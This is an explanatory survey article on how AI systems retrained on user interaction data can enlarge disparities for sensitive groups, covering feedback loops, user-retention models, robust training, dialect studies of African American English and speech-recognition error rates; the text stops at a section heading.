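# How AI systems trained on user interactions can amplify discrimination against sensitive populations

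## How a model learns from its users, and how a group can lose by it

Many AI systems learn from what people do with them. A search engine records which results people click, a video site records how long they watch, and a chatbot company records conversations and ratings. When a company uses these records to train a model, they are called interaction data. They cover some groups better than others. If they leave a group out or describe it badly, the system can end up treating that group worse than others, and that treatment then shapes the data the system learns from next. The harm can be greatest for sensitive populations, meaning groups at particular risk of unfair treatment because of, for example, race, sex, sexuality, disability, dialect, schooling or mental health.

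A voice assistant, for example, waits for a stretch of silence to detect when a request is over. If the wait is too short, it cuts people off, and if it is too long, everyone finds it slow. People who stutter often fall silent in the middle of a sentence, so they need a longer wait than most.

The maker can use records of past requests to learn how long a device should wait. A log records the sound and pauses of each request, and whether the person had to start again. Engineers fit a model to the log by adjusting the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the recorded behaviour as closely as possible. They then send the new model to the devices, where it changes the responses people get. People adapt by speaking in shorter sentences, repeating themselves or giving up on the device. The log also records these reactions, and the model learns from them at the next retraining. A cycle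 like this, in which a model's outputs change the data used to retrain it, is called a feedback loop.

### One setting for a hundred people

This can go wrong even if nobody at the company dislikes people who stutter. The problem can start with what "as closely as possible" means. Standard practice is to minimise the average error over all the data, which textbooks call empirical risk minimisation, or more plainly, average-loss training.

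Suppose 100 people use the assistant and it has one wait time for all of them. Ninety need 1 second and ten need 3 seconds. If the error for each person is the square of the difference between the wait they need and the wait they get, the best single setting is the mean, 1.2 seconds. The ninety wait 0.2 seconds too long and hardly notice. The ten get 1.8 seconds less than they need and are cut off. A setting of 2 seconds would miss everyone's need by the same amount, but training would not favor it because its average squared error is 1.0, compared with 0.36 for 1.2 seconds. If the error is the size of the difference instead of its square, the ten fare even worse, because the best setting is then exactly 1 second, the same as if they were not in the data.

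*BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule. The total error is the sum of each group's average error multiplied by its share of the data, and the corrections that training makes to the model are weighted by the same shares. In the example, when the setting is 1.2 seconds, the error for each of the ten users is nine times as large as for each of the ninety, so each of the ten pulls on the setting nine times as hard. But there are only one-ninth as many of them, so the two groups' pulls cancel.

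A more flexible model could learn separately how long to wait for each kind of speaker. To do this for people who stutter, it would need enough recordings of them.

### Five ways to lose

Too little data from a group is therefore a problem even for a model that could in principle treat everyone well. Wang and colleagues studied the automatic scoring of short science answers by eighth-grade pupils in California. Pupils still learning English wrote about 14% of the answers, but their top-scoring answers made up less than 1% of the total. A scoring model learns what a top answer looks like almost entirely from fluent writers, and may treat their phrasing as part of what makes the answer good. An English learner who knows the science but words it differently would then get a lower score.

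Plenty of data does not help if it measures the wrong thing. Engineers often cannot measure the quantity they care about, so they train on a recorded substitute, called a proxy label, such as cost of care in place of illness. The proxy may mean different things for different groups. For example, a news site might treat the time a reader spends on a page as a sign of interest, but someone who reads slowly or uses a screen reader can spend twice as long on an article without being any more interested in it than other readers. More data of this kind only makes the model's wrong predictions more confident.

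Some systems receive outcome data only for the people they select, which is called selective observation. Hiring software gets performance data only on people the firm hired, and lending software gets repayment data only on people who received loans, as Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*. If an early version underrates a group, few of its members are selected, so there is little data to correct the error and it persists.

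A model can also learn from how other people treat the group. Users insult its members, report their posts or give their work bad ratings, and the system logs all this as ordinary use. A language model trained on forum posts will learn that the group's name tends to appear near abuse. A filter trained on complaints may associate the group with rule-breaking. The training process cannot distinguish patterns caused by prejudice from the patterns engineers want the model to learn.

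Many systems also go beyond predicting behaviour and pick whatever gets the most clicks, watching time or thumbs-up, most of which come from the majority. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content* (2023) compared Twitter's own ranking, built to draw reactions, with a plain newest-first timeline. The tweets picked by the ranking expressed more hostility towards the opposing political camp, by 0.24 standard deviations (about a quarter of the typical spread), and left readers feeling worse about that camp. The researchers also tried ranking by what readers said they wanted to see. Hostile tweets became rarer, but mainly those aimed at the reader's own side; hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Political camps are not sensitive populations in the usual sense, so applying this to, say, disabled or gay users is an inference. But a small minority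 is an out-group for nearly all the users whose reactions shape the ranking, and it is hard to see why asking those users what they want to see would protect it.

### Copying a disparity and enlarging it

A disparity is a measured difference between groups in how well a system works for them or in what it gives them. An AI system can amplify a disparity or only repeat it, and the two can call for different repairs. Critics often say "amplifies" when the system may only be repeating the disparity. Wang and colleagues measure amplification as the gap between groups in the model's outputs minus the gap in its training data. Suppose human scorers give the top score to 30% of fluent pupils and 10% of learners, a gap of 20 points. If the model gives it to 31% and 9%, the gap is 22 points and the amplification is 2 points. Zero means the model has preserved the gap, and a negative number means it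 has narrowed it.

By this measure, the extra gap grows when the model gives undeserved top scores mostly to fluent pupils, and when it misses deserved ones mostly among learners. On five real test questions, the two effects together widened the gap by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, or about 3.4 to 9.0% of the gap already there. The increase was small but statistically significant on every question over ten repeated runs. Wang and colleagues had cut the training data to 1% of what they had, to imitate a typical small test, so the figures are weak evidence about models with ample data. Adding 20 artificial top answers in learners' style reduced the amplification on four questions. On the fifth it rose slightly, and adding 20 more real answers did no better.

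Any case can go on a scale with three steps:

- the model copies a disparity that was already in its data;
- it enlarges the disparity in one training;
- it enlarges the disparity further over successive retrainings.

Only the last of these needs a feedback loop. Copying alone can do great damage, since one model may apply an old disparity to millions of new people. Averaging is part of the reason a single round of training can enlarge a gap. *Position* (2026), a call for more study of what happens to models during training, cites work on classifiers in which amplification arose mainly when the group was easier to recognise than what the model was meant to identify. For language models, the paper says that each of the several stages of training could amplify, preserve or dampen a bias, and that there is a lack of studies tracing a bias through the whole process.

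The evidence falls into three grades. The best comes from observing live systems, often through audits in which outsiders test a deployed system and compare its outputs for different groups. The next best comes from experiments in which researchers train real models on real data without deploying them to users. The weakest comes from simulations, where the users are invented and the results can be no better than the assumptions about how users behave.

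Growth in bias over successive retrainings is the hardest step to observe, because researchers have to keep measuring as the system changes. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, looked for studies that had tested a remedy for bias over repeated rounds, either in simulation or on live users. They screened 347 papers and kept 24, just over half of which measured the system's performance but not its fairness. They also cite a survey in which 115 of 127 studies tested their methods without updating the model. A remedy that works at first may well fail by the fifth retraining, and most of these studies' tests would not detect the failure.

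### Five kinds of feedback loop

The term "feedback loop" covers several different things. Pagan and colleagues reviewed 24 papers and classified feedback loops by the part of the process that a system's decision feeds back into.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Bias it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who goes on using the system | Non-native speakers abandon a voice assistant that mishears them | Representation: the data no longer match the population |
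| Individual | The people themselves | Readers' opinions shift with the news a site recommends | Historical: the data are accurate, but reflect earlier unfair treatment |
| Feature | What the system records about a person | Repaying a loan raises a credit score | Measurement: the records fit some groups worse than others |
| ML model | Which outcomes enter the training data | A lender sees repayment only from people who got loans | Representation |
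| Outcome | The result that the model was predicting | A higher interest rate makes a "risky" borrower likelier to default | Measurement |

The "ML model" loop is another name for selective observation. Several loops can run at once. For example, a loan decision can change a person's finances, their credit score, the lender's data and the pool of future applicants.

Pagan and colleagues simulated each loop in a recommender with 1,000 users in two groups and a single item to recommend. In most runs, average interest in the item, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.7 in group 1 and 0.3 in group 2. In the sampling loop, users who did not get the recommendation left, and new users joined in proportion to each group's current share of users. Group 2 shrank from 504 users to 89 and stayed at about that level. In the individual loop, recommendations changed users' tastes, and the two groups' tastes grew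 further apart.

The feature loop did the opposite. Both groups were equally interested, but the system began by underestimating group 2's interest by 0.2. As clicks came in, its records grew more accurate, and after 50,000 steps the error had almost disappeared. Under selective observation, the error for group 1 vanished quickly, but the error for group 2 took much longer to disappear because the system learned about that group only from the few members who got the recommendation by chance. The users are invented and their behavior is simplified, so the numbers have no meaning outside the model. But the simulation does show that knowing a loop exists is not enough to predict whether a disparity will grow or shrink.

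Unequal treatment can also grow unevenly. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which used real crime data from Baltimore, found that unequal treatment grew in most scenarios, but could subside when the pattern of reported crime shifted and then intensify again. The speed of growth differed between the three systems it compared.

The words "positive" and "negative" are best avoided here because the same harmful feedback loop can be called both. In engineering, a positive loop reinforces a change, while some writers on fairness call a loop negative because its results are bad.

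### When a model's outputs become its training data

The most direct loop arises when a model's outputs go back into its training data. For example, people let software tag their photos and post them online, and a company later collects the tagged photos to train the next version. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) derives a condition under which the loop remains stable.

Their illustration uses pictures of women in hospital clothes, with nothing to show whether each is a nurse or a doctor. In the original data, 67% are labeled "nurse". A model that always picks the most likely label will label every new picture "nurse", which maximizes its accuracy. Adding as many of these newly labeled pictures as there were old ones raises the share labeled "nurse" to 83%. A model that instead labels a random two-thirds of the new pictures "nurse" makes more mistakes but keeps the share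 at 67%.

The general result concerns models whose bias stays close to that of their training data. Call the largest expected difference between the two δ. In each round, people add *m* new examples and the model adds *k*, and engineers retrain on everything collected so far. Then, however many rounds go by, the model's bias will on average differ from that of the original human data by no more than

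(*m* + *k*) / *m* × δ.

If the model supplies half of the new examples, the limit is 2δ; if it supplies 80%, the limit is 5δ. With no new human examples, *m* is zero and the guarantee no longer holds. The proof also assumes that δ does not increase as the dataset grows, and that people keep producing the same kind of data.

Taori and Hashimoto then ran such loops with real models and got three quite different results. An image classifier trained on pictures, half of them of dogs, drifted by only 0.8 percentage points when it produced 80% of the new labels itself, and by 0.3 points when it produced half. Its accuracy improved because it had more data, so a developer might accept the drift.

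The results for gender labels were much worse. In pictures of activities that mostly showed women, 70% of the people were women, but the first model labelled 90% as women. That makes δ about 20 points and the limit useless. After 16 rounds, the model labelled 97% of the people in these pictures as women, or 95% when half the new labels were human. The first training therefore added 20 points, and all the later retraining added at most 7. In activities that mostly showed men, the labels drifted towards men.

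In the remaining experiment, a small language model completed sentences from a collection in which 23% were toxic. When the model drew its words at random according to their probability, the toxic share of its output stayed at its starting level of 14.5% as the loop ran. When it searched for the most probable continuation, the toxic share fell to about 11.5%, but the model's overuse of quotation marks more than doubled, an increase beyond the theoretical limit.

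*Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) describes experiments with chains of models in which each model learned from the outputs of the one before. In one set-up, each classifier learned from labels that its predecessor had assigned. On two sets of coloured digits, accuracy fell by 10 to 15% over 40 generations and unfairness between the colour groups rose. In another set-up, image generators learned from their predecessors' images. With photographs of celebrities, the minority gender group eventually fell to 0% of the generated faces. With a collection of faces balanced by race and gender, however, the groups kept their shares, although the images decayed.

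The findings of Wyllie and colleagues conflict with those of Taori and Hashimoto less than they seem to. Taori and Hashimoto's guarantee does not apply when no fresh human data enter the chain, as in the main runs by Wyllie and colleagues. When Wyllie and colleagues made half the data real, the decline slowed greatly. A deeper difference is that Taori and Hashimoto's model only labels pictures that come from the world, while a generator produces the pictures themselves. A group can therefore vanish from the generator's data altogether, which a limit on biased labelling does not prevent.

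Wyllie and colleagues also found that the decline is easy to miss. Each classifier in a chain looked nearly 100% accurate and almost perfectly fair when judged against its predecessor's labels, and the damage was visible only when it was judged against the original data. To counter the decline, they balanced each training batch more evenly across groups and classes. This reduced unfairness in several of the chains, but it failed where the first generator could not produce enough usable faces from the smaller racial groups.

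Language models show a similar pattern on a smaller scale. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeatedly trained a small model on biographies it had partly written, then tested how well it identified the occupations of real men and women. Their score for the gap between the sexes rose from 13.18 to 19.38 over five rounds. They argue that fairness decays before general ability does. The best support comes from a variant in which they restarted from an earlier model each time. Its gap reached 17.51 after one round, while its score on a broad knowledge test had not changed. In the main version, however, the largest jump in the gap came in round four, when the knowledge score had already dropped by a fifth.

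When the model wrote whole biographies from a few examples, the gap rose to 18.82 in round two and then fell to 13.45, close to where it began. This was hardly a recovery, because the model's accuracy at naming occupations had fallen from 80% to 72%, and its score on the knowledge test had fallen from 42% to 25%, about the score expected from guessing.

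## Text autocomplete and the users who give up on it

Autocomplete software learns which words to suggest from text that people have written, so it works best for those who write like the majority. People whose words it rarely guesses have little reason to keep it on, and once they turn it off, the company stops collecting data from their typing. The next version then learns from a narrower set of people and may guess even worse for others who write like the people who left.

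Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. They showed that training a system to minimize average loss can drive a group out even if all groups start equal in size and equally well served. They also proposed a remedy and tested it on autocomplete with paid workers as the users. The mathematics is stronger than the experiment. There was little evidence in 2018 that real users leave in this way, and there is still little now.

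### Who stays for the next round

The model runs in rounds. In each round people use the system, some of them leave, newcomers arrive, and engineers retrain on data from whoever is there. For each group,

next round's users = current users × retention + newcomers,

or in symbols,

λₖ(*t* + 1) = λₖ(*t*) × ν(Rₖ) + bₖ.

Here *k* is the group, *t* is the round, and λₖ(*t*) is the group's expected number of users in that round. Rₖ is the current model's average error for members of the group. The retention function, ν, converts that error into the fraction of members who stay, which falls as the error rises. The number of newcomers from the group, bₖ, is the same in every round. The groups affect each other only through the model, because each group's share of the users determines its weight the next time the model is trained.

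A small example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose one group of users is at −1 on a line and the other is at +1, and the system has to pick a single point for everyone. Each person's error is the square of their distance from that point, and the fraction who stay is exp(−error), or 2.718 raised to the power of minus the error. In every round, 316 newcomers join each group. With 500 users in each group, average-loss training picks the midpoint, 0. Everyone's error is then 1, about 37% of each group stays, and the newcomers replace those who left. This can continue indefinitely if nothing disturbs the system.

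Now suppose it starts with 550 users at +1 and 450 at −1. The best single point is the mean, 0.1. The larger group's error falls to 0.81 and 44% of its members stay, while the smaller group's error rises to 1.21 and only 30% stay. After newcomers join, the groups have 561 and 450 members. The larger group's share rises from 55.0% to 55.5% after one round, 56.0% after two, about 63% after ten, and about 77% after twenty, when it has roughly 1,160 members and the smaller group has 350. By then, about 80% of the larger group stays each round, but only about 10% of the smaller group does. In the long run, the smaller group settles near 322 members, nearly all newcomers who leave after one round, while the larger group grows without limit because hardly anyone leaves it.

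In the first round, the gap between the groups grew from 100 users to 110. If the same fraction of both groups had stayed, it would have shrunk to about 37, since newcomers arrive in equal numbers. It grew because retraining had moved the model towards the larger group, so more of that group's members stayed and fewer of the other's did. An equal split is unstable if a small gap grows over a round. This depends on how much worse the model gets for one group when it moves towards the other, how sharply retention falls as errors rise, and how many people leave regardless of errors. In Hashimoto and colleagues' formula, the conflict between the groups is 4 in this example, and the equal split is unstable above about 3.4.

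This result is not inevitable, and it can depend on how strongly people react to errors and how error is measured. If people reacted twice as strongly, so that the fraction staying was exp(−2 × error), the same gap of 100 users would shrink to 69 in one round. So many people from both groups would leave that the equal numbers of newcomers would soon even out the group sizes. But if the error is plain distance instead of its square, no retention function can make the equal split stable. The best single point moves all the way to the larger group as soon as that group has one extra member, just as the best wait time for the voice assistant was exactly the one the majority needed.

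Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a case closer to real machine learning. A classifier used one straight line to sort examples from two groups, each starting with 1,000 members. One line worked well for both groups, but the best line for either group alone was no better than random guessing for the other. When one group became slightly smaller by chance, training tilted the line a little towards the larger group. This shrank the smaller group further, which tilted the line more. After about 300 rounds, accuracy for the smaller group fell rapidly in most runs. After 500 rounds, that group had almost disappeared from the data.

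Two assumptions make the loop stronger than it might be in practice. First, each retraining uses only current users' data. If a company also trained on its old logs, the model's accuracy for a group that had left would fall more slowly. Second, the examples use very simple models, which can improve for one group only by getting worse for the other. More flexible models would not necessarily have this limitation.

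### A remedy that needs no group labels

One way to stop the loop is to measure each group's error and correct for it, but most services do not know their users' race, dialect or disability, and asking can cause other problems. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore used distributionally robust optimization, a training method that protects small groups without identifying them. Engineers give some examples more weight and others less, within a fixed limit, and train the model to minimise the average error under the weights that make it largest.

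They set the limit by choosing the smallest group they want to protect, say 10% of users. The opponent can then put all the weight on any group of at least that size. The error under the worst weights is therefore at least as high as the average error of any such group, so reducing it limits the average error of every such group.

Searching through all possible weights sounds hopeless, but the problem has an equivalent form, called its dual, that is much easier to compute. It minimises

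C × √(average of [error − η]₊²) + η.

The brackets with the plus sign mean that a negative result counts as zero. A search finds the threshold η (eta). C grows as the smallest protected group shrinks, from about 5.7 for a group of 20% to 12.8 for one of 10%. For a given threshold, training ignores every example whose error is below it, squares the excess for the rest, and minimizes the average.

In the earlier voice assistant example, ninety people need a wait of 1 second and ten need 3. Minimizing average loss gives a wait of 1.2 seconds, which leaves each of the ninety with a squared error of 0.04 and each of the ten with 3.24. With a threshold of 1, only the ten count, each with an excess of 2.24. Training then lengthens the wait to 2 seconds, where everyone's squared error is exactly 1 and no excess is left. A longer wait would push the ninety above the threshold. The full formula also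 gives a threshold of 1 in this case.

The same method picks the midpoint for the two groups on the line, even when their sizes differ, so each group keeps 37% of its members. Groups of 550 and 450 become 518 and 482, then 507 and 493, and the gap soon disappears.

Hashimoto and colleagues proved a more general result: if the worst group's error stays low enough in every round, no group's share falls below the chosen minimum. How low the error must be depends on the retention function, which nobody knows for a real service, and they acknowledge that the condition is hard to check. In their simulated classifier, the method kept the smaller group's accuracy at about 80%, and at 75% even when that group was only 1% of the data.

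### Tweets sorted by estimated dialect

To test the method on real text, Hashimoto and colleagues took majority and minority writing from a collection of tweets that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) had built for *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*. That paper is about African American English (AAE), a variety of English with its own grammar, pronunciation and vocabulary that many Black Americans speak. Language software at the time was trained mostly on mainstream written English, and there was little AAE text to test it on.

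Twitter does not record its users' race, so Blodgett and colleagues worked from location. They started with 59.2 million tweets with coordinates attached, sent by 2.8 million people in the United States in 2013. They matched each tweet to its census block group, an area of typically 600 to 3,000 people, and assigned each user the average racial make-up of the places they tweeted from. They then used a statistical model to learn which words were associated with which kind of neighbourhood. The model could classify a tweet from a mostly Black neighbourhood as something else if it used none of the associated words. The researchers kept users for whom the model estimated the use of words associated with Black neighbourhoods at 80% or more. This gave them 830,000 tweets, and a matching set for white neighbourhoods had 7.3 million.

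The dialect assigned to a tweet in this collection is therefore an estimate based on place and vocabulary. Not all Black Americans speak AAE, and some AAE speakers are not Black. Blodgett and colleagues call the census figures only a rough proxy for an author's demographics. Still, the estimate picks up real features of AAE. Linguists have long described the habitual "be", which marks something that happens regularly, as in "I be tripping". It was about 12 times as common in the AAE set as in the white-aligned one. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, 30 were at least as common in AAE text as elsewhere. Because the selection favours authors who use distinctive words the most, the collection probably makes the two ways of writing look more different than they are for most people.

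The same study found that a group's writing can be lost from training data even when its members keep using the service. Before engineers train a model on English tweets, they often run a program that removes tweets in other languages. Blodgett and colleagues tested a popular one on tweets from 2014, and it classified 96.8% of the strongly white-aligned tweets as English but only 80.1% of the strongly AAE ones. Filtering with it would therefore remove about a fifth of the AAE tweets and 3% of the others. In an earlier check of 300 tweets that this program or Twitter's own software had not classified as English, only 3 were clearly in another language. Combining the program with the dialect model raised the share classified as English to 99.9% for the white-aligned tweets and 99.5% for the AAE ones, so this loss was easy to fix once someone had looked for it.

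Software that analyses grammar had a similar gap. Blodgett and colleagues marked the grammatical links in a set of tweets by hand. One widely used program found 80% of those links in white-aligned tweets and 64% in AAE tweets. Another found 71% and 50%. Later sections cover the errors of speech recognisers on Black speakers and of toxicity filters on AAE tweets.

### A thousand people retyping tweets

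Hashimoto and colleagues trained each autocomplete system on 366,361 tweets. They set the share of tweets in African American English (AAE) at 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90%, and for each mix they trained one system to minimize average loss and another with the robust method. All ten systems were very simple models that chose each suggestion based only on the previous word.

The typists came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker got ten tweets, all in either AAE or Standard American English, and retyped them with a mouse and an on-screen keyboard while suggestions appeared in a drop-down menu. Fifty workers tried each combination of system and tweet type, for 1,000 in all. The workers then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the suggestions in their own writing.

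Hashimoto and colleagues treated the fraction of workers who said yes as the retention rate for that mix of training data. They estimated the rates for mixes in between, then used the update rule to calculate how the two groups would grow or shrink. In this simulation, the robust method raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.7 to 0.85, while lowering the majority's only slightly. The difference in user numbers was larger because changes in retention compound from round to round.

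The experiment gives evidence that the mix of training data and the training method affect how people rate an autocomplete system. No worker used a system twice, and no system learned from the workers' typing. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated the rest of the feedback loop because, they say, running the rounds for real would have cost too much.

The evidence for even the first link is weaker than it appears. Workers who retyped AAE tweets did not have to speak AAE. Non-speakers may welcome help with unfamiliar spellings, while speakers may mind more when the software gets those spellings wrong. The "retention" figure comes from a hypothetical question, and people who say they would use a free tool often do not. It is also unclear what the satisfaction score measures, because the study's appendix links it in one place to a question about the suggestions and in another to a question about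 how happy workers were with the paid task. With only 50 workers in each condition, a retention rate of 70% has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so a rise of 15 points is encouraging but could partly be luck.

In their written comments, workers unexpectedly seemed to value a correctly completed slang word more than a correctly completed common one. Hashimoto and colleagues think this is why the minority's scores were so high under the robust method. Training error does not capture that preference, so an engineer who looks only at errors may misjudge which users are about to leave.

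The robust method also has limits, most of which arise because group membership is unknown. It protects whoever has large errors. If some people in a well-served majority make very unusual requests, the method may protect them instead of the minority. Garbled text, spam and mistakes also produce large errors. Classical statistics often gives such outliers less weight, but this method gives them more, so an attacker could exploit it by submitting junk that looks like data from a badly served group. Hashimoto and colleagues leave open whether any method can protect unknown minorities and resist bad data at the same time.

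They also advise against using it to decide on loans, admissions or criminal cases, where the groups at risk are known from history and may not be the people with the largest errors. The stakes are lower for autocomplete, but the method still rests on a contestable view of fairness, which they take from the philosopher John Rawls, that a system should do as well as possible for whoever it serves worst. A critic could reply that helping a thousand people isn't worth making typing slightly slower for a million. The autocomplete results avoid this dispute because the majority lost so little.

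### Fairness rules that make people leave

A developer who knows which group each user belongs to could instead impose a fairness rule at every retraining. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) showed in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* that this can backfire. They used the same update rule, with two groups and a system that accepts everyone whose score is above a threshold, which may differ between the groups.

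Without a fairness rule, the developer can set each group's threshold where it causes the fewest errors for that group, so a group's size doesn't affect how well the system serves it. A fairness rule makes each threshold depend on the other. One common rule, statistical parity, requires the system to accept the same fraction of both groups. Another, which Zhang and colleagues call equal opportunity, requires it to accept the same fraction of unqualified people in each group. In general, no pair of thresholds that obeys the rule is best for both groups. Because training minimises the total error, it settles on a compromise that favours the group with more users.

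If people leave when the system gets them wrong, as they might with a speech recogniser or a medical test, the group sizes change. The larger group gets the better threshold, so fewer of its members leave, its share grows, and the next retraining shifts the compromise further in its favour. Zhang and colleagues proved that under these rules, if the system starts with almost no users, a group whose share begins to fall will keep losing share in every later round. The rule still equalises its chosen quantity, such as the fraction of people who get a positive decision, but people leave because of errors, and the errors become more and more unequal.

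Each group's share of users eventually settles at a level that depends on how many people join and how many leave. Suppose equal numbers from both groups join each round, and retention settles at 90% in one group and 60% in the other. The first group ends up four times as large, with 80% of the users, because it loses 10% of its members each round while the second loses 40%. In simulations with artificial data, one group became a small minority even in some runs where it had more newcomers than the other. The decline can also speed up over time, for example if the members the system treats worst leave first, which changes what the next model learns about their group.

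A rule that equalises the error itself keeps each group's share of users in line with its share of newcomers, because users in both groups then leave at the same rate. But if the system cannot do as well for one group as for the other, it can equalise the errors only by serving the better-served group worse than it could. More people then leave than necessary, which the shares alone do not show.

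Equalising errors is also the right rule only if errors are what drives people away. Loan applicants may care much more about being turned down than about whether the lender judged their risk correctly. In that case, equalising approvals would keep both groups, while equalising errors might not. Zhang and colleagues describe how to find the right rule from a model of why people leave, but acknowledge that developers rarely fully know this. They also ran their models on a well-known set of census records about income, with groups defined by sex, race or nationality. Because the records don't show whether anyone left a service, Zhang and colleagues had to invent the departures.

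Later theoretical work has mostly refined the model, and the three papers described here all use a formula to determine who leaves. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) adds that factors the system cannot observe affect how likely each person is to stay, so the users who remain are not typical of those who joined. *Asymptotically Fair Participation in Machine Learning Models* (2023) develops a training method that accounts for future changes in each group's size. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (2024) tests fairer retraining methods over 30 to 50 rounds, partly on credit records with groups defined by age.

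### Looking for departures in real services

Outsiders can't easily check these formulas, because public datasets rarely show when somebody stopped using a service. *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (2021), a study of how well recommendations serve different demographic groups, could not track departures for this reason. Companies do have the records, but the A/B tests they usually run before releasing a new version leave out people who have already left. In an A/B test, a company gives the new version to some of its current users and compares them with the rest. The short web page *Discrimination in ML* points out that this tunes the model to its current users and may make it worse for protected groups over time.

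Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured how a chatbot's refusal of a request affects whether people leave the conversation. A chatbot's responses are partly random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared such cases in two large collections of real conversations to estimate the effect of the refusal itself. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data for a precise estimate, a refusal lowered the chance that the person would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. In one of these, people seemed, if anything, more likely to continue, apparently because they kept retrying the refused request, so staying does not always mean that a person is being served well.

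The study measures whether people continue a conversation, not whether they come back the next week, and it does not compare demographic groups. But the method needs only existing logs and costs about 30 cents per 1,000 conversations. A company that could estimate its users' dialect, as Blodgett and colleagues did, could use the method to find out whether a refusal or a misunderstanding makes AAE speakers more likely than other users to leave.

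Two other studies followed people for longer. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) reports an experiment on a job-matching platform that changed its recommendations to keep more users. Fewer of the users who got the new recommendations left, but the difference could have been due to chance. Detecting a difference in departures takes a lot of people, which makes small groups hard to compare. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) found that chatbot users who tried a wider variety of requests in their first few sessions stayed longer. If a group's first attempts fail more often, its members may experiment less and leave sooner, but that is a guess. No published study seems to have followed a sensitive population through several retrainings of a live system and counted who left.

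There is more evidence about people who never start using AI tools. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) uses Microsoft's usage data from 147 countries and economies. Where the main language has little text online, 9.9% of working-age people used AI tools in 2025, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. Much of that difference reflects income and internet access. After adjusting for both, and for electricity and age, Misra and colleagues estimated that language lowered the share of users by 2.1 percentage points, about a fifth of the level in those countries. The estimate is rough, and the true fraction could be anywhere from 4% to 38%. Two of the four statistical methods could not quite rule out zero effect.

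In the 2018 model, this would be a difference in newcomers, which the model holds constant. If bad service also discourages people from joining, the loop is stronger than the model implies. But the gap did not change significantly between 2024 and 2025, so there is no sign yet that it is reinforcing itself, though one year is a short period.

People can also keep using a system but switch to a language it handles better. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) analysed 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people in 227 countries and territories had with Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. In Asian and African countries, people used English far more than the number of English speakers there would suggest, especially where chatbots handled the local languages badly. A company that only counted its users would miss this problem,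 even as its logs contained less and less of the data it needed to improve in those languages. The study excluded anyone with fewer than five conversations, so it does not cover people who tried the chatbot once or twice and gave up.

Users can also stop using a system for difficult tasks but keep using it for easy ones. In music data from Last.fm, the people who listened least got better recommendations than those who listened slightly more. *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* suggests this may be because people who get poor recommendations stop using the service every day but still come back when they want something very mainstream. If so, the system looks accurate for them because they no longer use it for anything difficult.

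*Should AI Mimic People?* (2025) provides the closest evidence on autocomplete itself. Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues interviewed 13 Black Americans about autocorrect, predictive text and ChatGPT, and watched how they reacted to the software's suggestions. Many were frustrated. Autocorrect changed their slang into nonsense, and spelling checkers underlined their names. One said of these tools that "it wasn't built for us". But on the whole they kept using the tools and kept writing in African American English. They undid the corrections, and some felt they had to put up with the software because they had few alternatives. Several also valued it for making professional emails sound more formal.

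Some users may give up on these tools only in part. One participant in Basoah and colleagues' study avoided AI tools for anything to do with race, and described a colleague who did not feel comfortable writing to ChatGPT in AAE. People who do this may still use the software for other things, but they give it little of the text it handles worst. If people also let it make their emails more standard, the text it collects from them will contain less AAE than they use. With only thirteen participants, the study cannot show how common any of this is. All of them already used such tools when they were recruited, so the study left out anyone who had given up on autocomplete for good.

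## Speech recognition and Black American speakers

Speech recognition software turns recorded speech into text. Phones use it to take commands, video sites use it to write captions, and doctors use it to dictate medical records. Tests have repeatedly found that it makes more mistakes with Black Americans than with white Americans. Some researchers suspect a feedback loop like the one proposed for autocomplete, but this loop is only partly documented.

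Engineers train speech recognisers on recordings with written transcripts. Many systems have two parts. The acoustic model estimates which speech sounds are in the recording, and the language model estimates which words are likely to come next. If a sound could be either "store" or "star", the language model gives "store" a higher probability after "walking to the". Newer systems such as OpenAI's Whisper do both jobs in a single network. In either design, training to minimise average loss gives the most weight to the kinds of speech most common in the recordings.

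### Scoring a transcript

The standard measure of a recogniser's mistakes is the word error rate. A person first writes down exactly what the speaker said. The error rate is then

(*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*,

where *S* is the number of words the software replaced with other words, *D* the number it dropped, *I* the number it added, and *N* the number of words the speaker said.

Suppose a speaker of African American English says "they walking to the store right now", and the software transcribes it as "they are walking to the star now". It has added "are", replaced "store" with "star" and dropped "right". Three errors in seven spoken words give an error rate of about 43%. The rate can exceed 100% if the software adds enough words.

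The formula counts all three errors equally, although the error involving "are" doesn't change the meaning and the one involving "star" ruins it. In *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024) examined 766 utterances by Black speakers that had been transcribed with error rates above 80%. About a third of the transcripts were still at least moderately similar in meaning to what the person had said, according to an automatic measure.

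Error rates also depend heavily on the recording. *Decoding disparities* tested Amazon's general transcription service on conversations between home-care patients and nurses. The error rate was 86% for utterances of under five words and 37% for those of more than eleven, mainly because the service assigned words to the wrong speaker. Comparing error rates between groups therefore means little unless the recordings are similar.

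### Five commercial systems in 2020

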